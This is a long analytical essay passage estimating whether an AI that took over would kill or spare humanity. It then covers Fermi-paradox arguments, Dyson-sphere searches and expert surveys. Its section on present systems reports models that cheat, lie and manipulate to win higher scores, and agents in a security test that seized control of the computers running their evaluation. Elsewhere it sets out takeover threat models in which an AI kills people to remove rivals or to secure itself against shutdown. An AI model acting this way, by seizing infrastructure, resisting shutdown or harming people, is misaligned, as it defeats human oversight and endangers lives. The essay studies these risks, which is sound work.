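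One reason machines might not keep humans alive is that living things contain energy. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. But all the life on Earth contains only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two, and the Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares replies that the AI can use both sources if living matter yields more energy than it takes to collect.

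The Sun's energy gives the AI a better reason to let humans die. If machines surrounded the Sun with collectors and left no gap for Earth, the planet would freeze, killing everyone on it even if the machines never attacked them.

Soares also thinks an AI would want to remove possible rivals, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He expects killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt. A reply to his post argues that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Guarding everyone at a kilowatt per person would take only about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. Fear of rivals is therefore a much stronger motive for killing people just after a takeover, when the AI has few machines, than it would be a century later.

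Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are mostly there because somebody likes them. He thinks people would need an AI that liked them to survive. He also thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made the case more fully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals have little to do with what its developers rewarded. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book's companion web page, adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem,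 so an AI that wanted labour or conversation could build something better at providing it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about humans, humans tend to die as a side effect.

I find this argument hard to fault for an AI that is completely indifferent and completely secure. Most of the disagreement is over whether an AI would be that indifferent.

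### What it would cost to spare people

In a reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He thought that an AI that spared them would mainly lose time, because keeping Earth liveable would slow its expansion, and he expected the delay to be about a month rather than a year. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimated that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it would eventually have.

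A rough calculation supports them. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so starting later means getting fewer of them. The furthest point that anything leaving now could reach is about 16 billion light years away, and every year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so:

fraction lost ≈ 3 × (years of delay) ÷ 16 billion

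The last row of the table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 4.1 billion reachable galaxies, with 100 billion stars in each.

| What the AI gives up | Fraction of its long-run resources |
|---|---|
| Three years' delay | 1 part in 1.8 billion |
| One year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion |
| One month's delay | 1 part in 64 billion |
| The Sun, permanently | 1 part in 400 billion billion |

Machines would give up almost nothing by leaving people the Sun, compared with waiting for them. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and that human societies spend far more than that on many minor aims, such as respecting gods that most people don't believe in.

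Even if these numbers are wrong by a factor of ten, scarcity would not force a patient AI with secure control to kill anybody. But we can't infer from them whether the AI would be patient or secure, or whether it would accept even this small loss.

Machines that spared people using as few resources as possible would not keep them as they are. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled, and that keeping only uploads might take closer to a trillionth of resources. He doesn't count someone as dead if they agreed to become an upload, or would approve of it on reflection. Some of the futures in which he thinks humanity survives may therefore contain no biological humans.

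### How people could die anyway

Christiano still thought that an AI takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people. This is consistent with his estimate of what an AI would give up by keeping humans alive, because that estimate covers billions of years, and people could die in the first few weeks.

He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AI systems. Suppose two of them control equal amounts of industry, which doubles every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people. The other ends up 6 per cent larger, so the share held by the one that paused falls from 50 per cent to about 48.6. If industry doubled every month, its share would fall to a third. Even the smaller loss is about a billion times what a single AI with no rivals would lose by pausing for a month. The two could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but they might be fighting at the time.

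Impatience has a similar effect. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as a human investor might, would value everything about 0.4 per cent less if it were delayed by a month. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would gain less from taking over, since most of the galaxies would be worth little to it by the time it reached them, and so it would be more willing to make a deal with people.

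A fairly weak AI might kill people to win a conflict with humans. It could threaten to kill large numbers of them to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Or killing people might be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back.

After the takeover, the danger would come from heat and construction. If industry on Earth kept doubling, its waste heat would make the planet unliveable after about 12 doublings. An AI that cared about people could expand at full speed until it had enough machines to build shelters, then slow down while it moved everyone inside, which would delay its expansion by a month. An AI that didn't do this would kill almost everyone as an unintended side effect of its expansion.

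Greenblatt estimated the odds of these possibilities in what he called low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thought it 85 per cent likely that AI systems in power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gave a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or failure to get round to it. The chance that the motive would exist and be enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He raised this a little because some AIs might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. He concluded that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people in about a quarter of takeovers.

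| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI that wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Overall, he put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. If humans avoided extinction, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die, so across both outcomes the average was about half of everyone alive. In later discussion he became a little more pessimistic about industrial expansion, and gave a 35 per cent chance that it would kill more than half of all people or do something as bad to them.

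Greenblatt and Christiano both gave estimates of around a half, but their agreement is weak evidence because they relied on nearly the same arguments and neither had any data.

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt, expected a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compared it to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. Similarly, hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then little stops the deaths from spreading. He also expected people to fight if the oceans heated up, which would give an AI that had been willing to ignore them a reason to exterminate them.

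He gave a 29 per cent chance that AI would leave humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die. He seems to have calculated this by dividing 33 per cent, the expected share of people killed if the middle outcome kills about half, by 37 per cent, the combined chance of the two deadlier outcomes. If so, he left out takeovers that kill fewer than 1 per cent of people, and including them would lower the figure.

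His point about resistance is a good one if people can see the danger coming and still have armies. It is less convincing if a superintelligence could disarm everybody first, since guarding people would then take very few resources.

### Whether caring slightly would be enough

Critics of Greenblatt's estimate object that an AI that cared slightly about people might not spend even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who likes opera but much prefers football may never go to the opera, however many free evenings they have. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it but always prefer some other use for its resources to keeping them alive.

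The one part in 64 billion lost to a month's delay is a tiny fraction, but it amounts to about 6.4 billion stars, or 0.8 of a star for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive. An AI that simply added up the value of everything would accept the delay only if it valued a human life at least as highly as 0.8 of a star put to its own favourite use. An AI that cared slightly about people might well not value them that highly.

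Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that is. People often behave like this. Few of us would kill a planet of peaceful aliens to gain an extra galaxy, however many stars it contained. Another reply to Soares suggests that an AI trained on human writing might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. It would then leave people alone because they were already there, even if it had no wish to create any.

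Greenblatt is right that this kind of motive is common in humans, and an AI trained on human writing could plausibly pick it up. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence would keep it. That depends on how training shapes motives and on what happens to them when an AI reflects on them or designs its successors, which calculations about galaxies can't help us predict.

An AI's slight interest in people could also turn out badly for them. Soares expects weak preferences about humans to get distorted. He compares the AI to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who would end up with something that only resembled nature. An AI that liked humans might prefer an improved version that was easier to please. It could also have other small preferences about Earth, such as restoring its ecosystems, that a planet without people might satisfy better.

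### Sparing people because of other powers

An AI might also spare its makers to protect its reputation. If it expanded through space, it could eventually meet aliens or their AI systems, and it would want them to trust it. Living, healthy humans would be evidence that it could restrain itself with weaker beings. Sparing them would also keep its options open, since killing them could not be undone. The AI might also spare humans because it suspected that it was running in a simulation built to see how it treated them.

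For this argument to work, the AI only needs to think aliens might exist, since it would give up so little by sparing people.

How persuasive an AI found this would depend on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. An AI using causal decision theory considers only the effects of its actions, so it would spare people only if it expected to benefit later. An AI using evidential decision theory considers what its choice would be evidence of. It might take its own mercy as a sign that AIs elsewhere are merciful too, or it might decide that ruthless AIs are the ones that prosper. An AI using functional decision theory chooses as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons in the same way. This probably gives it the strongest reason to be merciful, because an agent like itself might one day have power over it.

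Some writers also expect acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each predicts that the other will do the same. A distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AI might do something our AI wants in return for keeping us alive. Greenblatt said that about 40 per cent of his confidence that an AI would have a slight motive to spare people came from the AI caring for its own reasons. The other 60 per cent came from trade of one kind or another, which depends on the behaviour of beings that nobody has observed.

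Keeping humans alive for the sake of reputation also has practical problems. Giving up a 64-billionth of one's wealth is weak evidence of good character. An alien visitor could find it hard to tell whether the humans it met were well, and the AI might need fewer resources to fake their happiness than to provide it. If advanced AIs can inspect each other's minds, they won't need this kind of evidence. Other powers might also want something else from humans, such as an undisturbed sample of humanity as it was in the 2020s.

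Stored copies would suit many of these purposes as well as living people. At the storage density that Armstrong and Sandberg thought reasonable, brain scans of everyone alive would fit into about 120 grams of diamond. The AI could revive people from the scans if a buyer appeared. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored brain states to aliens, but he thinks most people would say those humans had already died. The argument from other powers therefore supports the survival of some record of humanity more strongly than the survival of biological humans.

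### Survival without power

Some people think the most likely outcome is that humanity survives but never regains control. One of them put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and the chance of people getting a significant part of the reachable universe at 2 per cent, and gave nearly all the remaining probability to a future in which people live reasonably well on whatever the machines allow them.

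This view offers some hope because a mature superintelligence would have no reason to exploit people. Farm animals and conquered peoples have suffered largely because somebody profited from using them, but a superintelligence would have no use for human labour or meat. If it wanted people to exist at all, it could make their lives pleasant using very few extra resources. Defenders of this view compare humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not want to wipe out if they could spare it safely and with little effort.

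People have driven many species to extinction when saving them would have cost very little, which is a reason for caution about how machines would treat us. But we do spend something on conservation, and if machines spent a similar fraction of their wealth on us, that would be far more than enough to keep us alive.

An AI would not have to care by exactly the right amount to keep people alive without sharing power with them, because the range of suitable amounts seems very wide. It would give up about 64 million times as much by granting people a thousandth of all the galaxies as by waiting a month to save them. Any AI whose generosity fell between those two amounts would let people live and give them almost nothing else. The same would be true if the machines had gained their position through peaceful competition, though people might then still hold some property.

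In this future humans would survive, but their share of the civilisation would be close to zero and machines would make the decisions. People might travel if the machines gave them ships, or they might spend the rest of history in the Solar System or in something like Bernal's human zoo. In the lectures with Wiblin, Christiano says that a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if we didn't die. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the loss of the wider future as a disaster, although they say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they have nothing against machines as such.

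### What present systems show about motives

Whether machines would keep humans alive depends so much on what the machines want that evidence about the motives of real AI systems is more useful than another estimate of the resources needed. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. The company listed several ways this could be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they got larger. It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

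METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but removed nothing from it.

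Their main reason for reassurance obviously wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which would by definition be capable enough.

In his November lectures, Christiano gave a more alarming account, arguing that training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example was a security test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. He thought this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. But the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

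These findings are evidence that a model can pursue something its developers didn't intend, but not that it would want people dead. An AI that wanted only a high score might have no use for other galaxies, so delaying expansion would hardly matter to it. But it would have a strong reason to make sure nobody could ever lower its score or switch it off, and killing everyone might look like the surest way to do that. If future AI systems have motives like this, the calculation about galaxies could be correct but leave out what matters most to them.

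Christiano says his numbers are personal judgements. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported his warning at the time that "most people could die". In November he called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and compared it to a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports his view that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

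Most present models treat people well most of the time, but researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. It was one of the main points of dispute between the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Good behaviour is some evidence that training can instil decent motives. But every model tested so far has depended on people for its electricity and computers, so none has faced the choice an AI would face after a takeover.

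## What the absence of visible alien civilisations can show

No AI on Earth has yet faced that choice, but if technological civilisations are common, machines elsewhere may have faced it long ago. The only way to find out what they chose is to search the sky, which astronomers have done for more than sixty years without finding a sign of another civilisation. Some writers take this as evidence that AI destroys its makers, and others as evidence that machines lose interest in space.

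### A galaxy old enough to cross

The Fermi question, which the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950, is why we see no alien civilisations when the galaxy is so old. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts that in 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated that a civilisation moving at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 years, or 2 million at most. The galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, which leaves time for 5,000 crossings even at the slower rate. Hart concluded that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy, because none has reached us.

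Hart was thinking of living colonists. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) notes that he mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crews for ships full of frozen zygotes. In 1980 Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating probes, and came to think that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. Tipler's version is harder to answer, because a civilisation whose members can't survive the trip, or don't want to make it, could still fill the galaxy by launching one working probe.

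The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that advanced civilisations would avoid building such dangerous machines. They also suggested that probes might have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reviews these replies and points out that such explanations require every civilisation to behave the same way, since a single one that built probes would be enough to fill the galaxy.

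Another reply is that settlement might be patchy. If each colony can reach only nearby stars, and many colonies never send anyone further, large empty regions may remain, and we could live in one. This explanation is more plausible for living settlers than for machines, because people would probably skip stars without a suitable planet, while a probe could build copies of itself from almost any asteroid.

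Hart's premise that nobody is here is also less certain than it seems. We would have noticed a city on the Moon, but not a 30-gram replicator, the size Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, lying switched off on one of the millions of asteroids that no spacecraft has visited.

### What searches have found

Large structures would be easier to find than small probes. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that surround their star with energy collectors, now known as a Dyson sphere. The collectors would block some of the star's visible light, making it look dimmer than it should. The civilisation would eventually have to release the energy it collected as heat, which would make the star look brighter in the infrared. Astronomers could detect this even if the civilisation weren't trying to contact us.

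The largest recent search for individual spheres is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light years. About 320,000 of them had clean detections at both of the infrared wavelengths where a sphere should show up best. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars behind partial spheres, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted a model well. After the team removed stars in dusty nebulae, faint detections and blended images, seven candidates remained, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars.

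Young stars often have warm dust around them that glows in the same way. But in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the seven stars, and three more with similar properties, looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs. The spectra they took showed no sign that the stars were young.

At least some of the candidates turned out to be stars that happened to line up with distant galaxies. WISE, the infrared telescope used for the search, cannot separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) looked at two of the candidates with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope, and in both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. At the distance of these stars, one arcsecond corresponds to more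 than 200 times the Earth–Sun distance. A sphere at the estimated temperature would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star, so even the Webb telescope would show the two as a single point.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other candidates by measuring whether the infrared light was centred on the star and by looking for faint neighbours in older images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*).

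| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D, E | The Webb telescope shows one |
| G | Radio telescopes show one more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong, from a radio source near B and a faint infrared neighbour of C |
| A | Suggestive, from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | None yet |

Candidate I is unlikely to be an exception. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination of it, but they found none of candidate D either, and the Webb telescope then showed a galaxy next to D. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated that dusty galaxies of the right kind are common enough to explain all seven original candidates by chance.

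The team's models covered spheres that capture at least a tenth of their star's light. Three of the seven candidates fitted slightly lower figures, of about 7 or 8 per cent, but the search could easily have missed much sparser spheres. It would probably have caught something like Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, which capture a third of the light. The five million stars searched are only about one in 20,000 of those in the galaxy, but they are easily enough to show that machines have not enclosed most of the stars around us. An earlier paper from the same project used more than 100 million stars and, in the most favourable case, limited partial spheres to about one star in 100,000, which still allows a million of them in the galaxy.

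Astronomers have also looked for galaxies full of such structures. In 2015 Griffith, Wright and colleagues reported on G-HAT, a survey that used WISE to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could be converting more than half, but ordinary dust and star formation probably explain their brightness. If none of the 100,000 has almost all of its stars enclosed, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 does. The survey could easily have missed a civilisation using a tenth of its galaxy's light.

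So the searches are evidence against the existence of civilisations that use most of a galaxy's energy, but they hardly limit the number that use little. None of the surveys described above would detect a society like ours, even one spread over a thousand planets.

### AI as the Great Filter

The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will give rise to an expanding civilisation. It might be a step we have already passed, such as the origin of life, or one that still lies ahead. Nick Bostrom has said he hopes we find no life on Mars, because if life started twice in one planetary system, starting it must be easy, and the filter would be more likely to lie in our future.

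The silence may not need a special explanation. Suppose there is an even chance that life begins on one habitable planet in ten, and an even chance that it begins on one in 10<sup>30</sup>. There is then a 50 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even though the average, about one planet in twenty, suggests a galaxy full of life. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord made a much more careful version of this argument and concluded that we could quite easily be alone in the observable universe.

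Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, puts the filter just ahead of us. He argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so every civilisation meets superintelligence while it is still confined to one planet, and most are destroyed by it. He suggests that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms of the Drake equation, this gives:

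N ≈ 0.01 × L

With L at 100 to 200 years, N is 1 or 2, so it is no surprise that radio searches have found nobody.

But the same numbers imply that a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years, which makes 50 million over the past 5 billion years. For us to have even a 5 per cent chance of finding the galaxy empty, fewer than about one in 17 million of them can have gone on to fill it. AI would have to kill far more reliably than any disease or weapon we know of. If life is much rarer than Garrett assumes, the filter need not be so strict, but the rarity of life would then explain more of the absence.

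A bigger problem is that a machine that destroys its makers could survive them and build probes and collectors, which we should be able to see. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that a powerful AI will tend to gather resources and expand unless someone carefully designs it not to. Even if all aliens lived like monks, he writes, their accidents with superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

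Garrett describes AI weapons escalating a conflict into nuclear war before any machine can survive by itself. This would destroy the machines along with their makers, leaving nothing for us to see. He also describes a superintelligence that no longer needs its makers and wipes them out with a virus. That superintelligence would survive, and Garrett grants that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space. Such disasters can therefore help explain why we see no alien civilisations only if they happen before machines can survive by themselves, or if they leave behind a machine that doesn't try to expand.

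The absence of visible alien civilisations is poor evidence about the danger of an AI takeover. We should see AI systems expanding through space whether they usually kill their makers first or serve them and expand on their behalf. Seeing no such expansion suggests that few civilisations get that far.

### Machines that stay at home

Perhaps machines survive but don't spread. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from Dick's Intelligence Principle and ask what a civilisation devoted to thinking would want. Their answer is somewhere cold. The most information that a computer can process with a given amount of energy is:

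I = E / (k × T × ln 2)

The maximum number of bits a computer can process with a given amount of energy is inversely proportional to its temperature. A computer at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, could therefore do about 110 times as much with each unit of energy as one at room temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move towards the dark outer edge of the galaxy, where they would be compact, efficient and hard to detect.

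Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that machines that don't need to pass on genes would not inherit the drive to spread, which living things have because natural selection favoured ancestors that spread. He therefore thinks a machine civilisation would be more like a city-state perfecting itself than an empire. He criticises futurists who explain human behaviour by evolution but still expect postbiological minds to want what evolution made us want.

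Ćirković is right that machines needn't inherit our urges, but selection doesn't require genes. In Hanson's model of the frontier, a few eager settlers could come to dominate even if most of their contemporaries stayed at home. An efficient civilisation would also still have reason to want more energy. A mind that can think 110 times as much with one star's energy could think 110 billion times as much with a billion stars, though there would be long delays between its parts. One star's energy is also finite, even if Ćirković is right that a civilisation could make it last far longer than the star does.

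John Smart's transcension hypothesis leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. As Ivliev summarises it, advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations will become too complicated for their members to run, so they will leave the big decisions to AI. If the desire to settle the galaxy comes mainly from romance and prestige, a rational AI would reject the idea. This is plausible for planting flags and crewed expeditions, and a rational AI might reject human settlement first.

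Ivliev accepts what Popov says about prestige, but argues that a rational AI would still want backups. Whether backups are worthwhile depends on this comparison:

p × V > c

p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of a backup programme. (Strictly, the left side should also include the chance that a backup would work.) Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, which has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Launching one a year would take less than a ten-millionth of the energy humanity already uses, if the launcher were perfectly efficient. In 10,000 years that would be enough for every star within 100 light years.

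This kind of expansion would be hard to detect because the probes would be small, spend most of their time dormant, limit their own copying and avoid worlds with life. It would also be partly biological, since the probes could carry genomes, embryos and records of ecosystems, though perhaps no living adults. Human biology could survive aboard probes in thousands of places, with no humans alive in most of them.

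Ivliev doesn't rely too heavily on the assumption that probes are quiet, which would conveniently explain why nobody has seen one. He thinks the most likely reason for the silence is that no civilisation old and stable enough to build such probes ever arose within reach of us. He proposes searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small artefacts. If careful searches found nothing there, that would be evidence against quiet probes, whereas a failure to detect waste heat would not.

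A quiet civilisation would still have to keep all its probes quiet for millions of years. If one in a million began to copy itself freely, its descendants could eventually become noticeable.

### Expansion between galaxies

Tipler's argument applies beyond our own galaxy, since machines that can cross it could probably reach others. Kipping's model of this has three inputs, which are how often a galaxy launches an expanding wave, how fast the waves move and how soon after the Big Bang they could begin. The fraction of galaxies that the waves have reached by now is:

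f = 1 − e<sup>−kλ</sup>

λ is the launch rate per galaxy, and k combines the time available with the volume of space from which a wave could have arrived, allowing for the expansion of the universe. Kipping solved for the rate at which half the universe would be full today.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Galaxies per launch | Stars per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
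| 10% | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 | 24 quadrillion |
| 10% | 4.5 billion years | 1 million | 100 quadrillion |
| Close to 100% | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion | 100 quintillion |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for life on them to develop as slowly as it did on Earth. Expanding ten times as fast makes each launch about a thousand times as effective, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A tenfold increase in the launch rate is enough to take the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full.

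Kipping infers his limit from our existence, so it doesn't depend on whether we could see the waves. It also doesn't depend on the waves consisting of machines, because crewed ships would give the same result if they travelled as fast and left no room for other civilisations to arise.

That makes it vulnerable to the objection that if expanding waves had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, anyone who wondered about it would have to live in the other 0.1 per cent. Kipping accepts that under one common rule, which treats us as a random choice from all the observers who exist, our existence tells us almost nothing about how full the universe is.

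Another rule gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If civilisations become more common in proportion to λ, the number of observers still around today is proportional to λe<sup>−kλ</sup>. This is largest when kλ is 1, and the universe is then 63 per cent full. Unlike the first rule, which is also respectable but makes our existence useless as evidence, this one suggests that expanding waves are common. That result depends heavily on the assumed link between civilisations and launches. The formula leaves out universes in which civilisations are common but almost never launch anything, which would have even more observers. Kipping replies that such a crowded universe would be hard to reconcile with the silence.

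Hanson, Martin and colleagues used a different model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They assumed that life must pass several very difficult steps to reach our level, so the chance of success rises steeply with time. Most civilisations should then appear much later than ours, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years, which makes our early arrival look strange. They explained it by proposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the regions they take over, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones to arise.

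Their model also has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often grabby civilisations appear and how fast they expand. They estimated that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Kipping warns that other researchers have strongly challenged the idea of hard steps, on which the model depends.

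We don't see these civilisations, on this account, because they move nearly as fast as the light that would reveal them. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning we would get is:

warning time = D × (c/v − 1)

A wave of expansion that started a billion light years away would be visible for 9 billion years before it arrived if it moved at a tenth of light speed, but for only about 10 million years if it moved at 99 per cent of light speed. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore good evidence against slow, bright expansion but much weaker evidence against fast expansion.

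The absence of visible aliens also affects estimates of the resources that humans or their machines might share. Olson calculated how much space we could claim if we saw another civilisation just starting to expand 3 billion light years away and began our own expansion at that moment, at the same speed. At half light speed, his formula gives us about 35 per cent of the volume we could have had without a rival. At 90 per cent of light speed we would get about 6 per cent, because by the time we saw them they would already have covered most of the distance to us. The volume we could claim is largest at around three quarters of light speed. Nobody has seen such a rival, so estimates of cosmic resources that leave aliens out may be right, but they could be much too high if fast expanders are on their way.

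### People or machines?

Suppose someone hopes to learn from the absence of visible alien civilisations whether civilisations spread as living beings or as machines. Before looking at the sky, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that civilisations in our part of the universe have spread as living beings, a 40 per cent chance that they have spread as machines, and a 40 per cent chance that none has spread. They are certain to see no spreading civilisation if there is none, but they might also see none because one has escaped notice.

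Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to total 100 per cent. If living and machine expansion each had a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the products would be 0.02, 0.04 and 0.4. The table also shows the results if machines are harder or easier to see.

| Chance that machines escape notice | Living beings | Machines | No expansion | Machines compared with living beings |
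|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 to 1 |
| 10%, the same as living beings | 4% | 9% | 87% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 3% | 32% | 65% | 10 to 1 |
| 2% | 5% | 2% | 93% | 1 to 2.5 |

If machine civilisations start out twice as likely as biological ones and both are equally visible, seeing neither makes both much less likely but leaves machines twice as likely. The ratio changes only if one kind is easier to see than the other, so anyone who cites the absence of visible civilisations as evidence for or against machine civilisations has to explain why machines would be easier or harder to see.

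A star surrounded by O'Neill habitats full of people would give off as much waste heat as one surrounded by computers using the same energy, but the temperature might differ. People need to live at about 300 kelvin, so their habitats' heat radiation would peak near 10 micrometres, close to one of the wavelengths that WISE measured. If Ćirković and Bradbury are right that computers work more efficiently in the cold, they might run at 50 kelvin, where their radiation would peak near 58 micrometres, well outside WISE's range. The Hephaistos models went no colder than 100 kelvin. A colder surface radiates much more weakly, so the computers would need about 1,300 times as much surface as the habitats to get rid of the same heat.

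Machines could also be harder to see because they would spread faster. Suppose the machine and human fronts in the earlier example of a race across the galaxy, moving at 40 and 2.5 per cent of light speed, both started 100 million light years from us. We would have about 150 million years to notice the machines before they arrived, and 3.9 billion years to notice the humans.

Growth has the opposite effect. After an industrial explosion, machines could be using a star's whole output long before a human population needed that much energy, which would make them brighter sooner and in more places. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so there is no good reason to move the ratio far in either direction.

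Even finding an alien structure might not show what happened to its builders. If the Webb telescope had found a real Dyson sphere around one of those dim red stars, its heat would have looked the same whether the builders lived inside it, owned it but lived on a nearby planet, or had died before the machines finished it.

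## Expert forecasts, public surveys and the stated aims of builders

The only AI builders we know of are on Earth, and they often say publicly what they want to happen to humanity. Researchers have also surveyed specialists about what they expect and the public about what they would accept. These are all opinions, though a few of the people who hold them may be able to act on them.

### Specialists on digital minds

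If machines replaced people, it would matter a great deal whether the machines felt anything. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely digital minds are and how fast they might multiply. They counted as digital minds only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly a being's life can go.

Eighteen of the respondents studied digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

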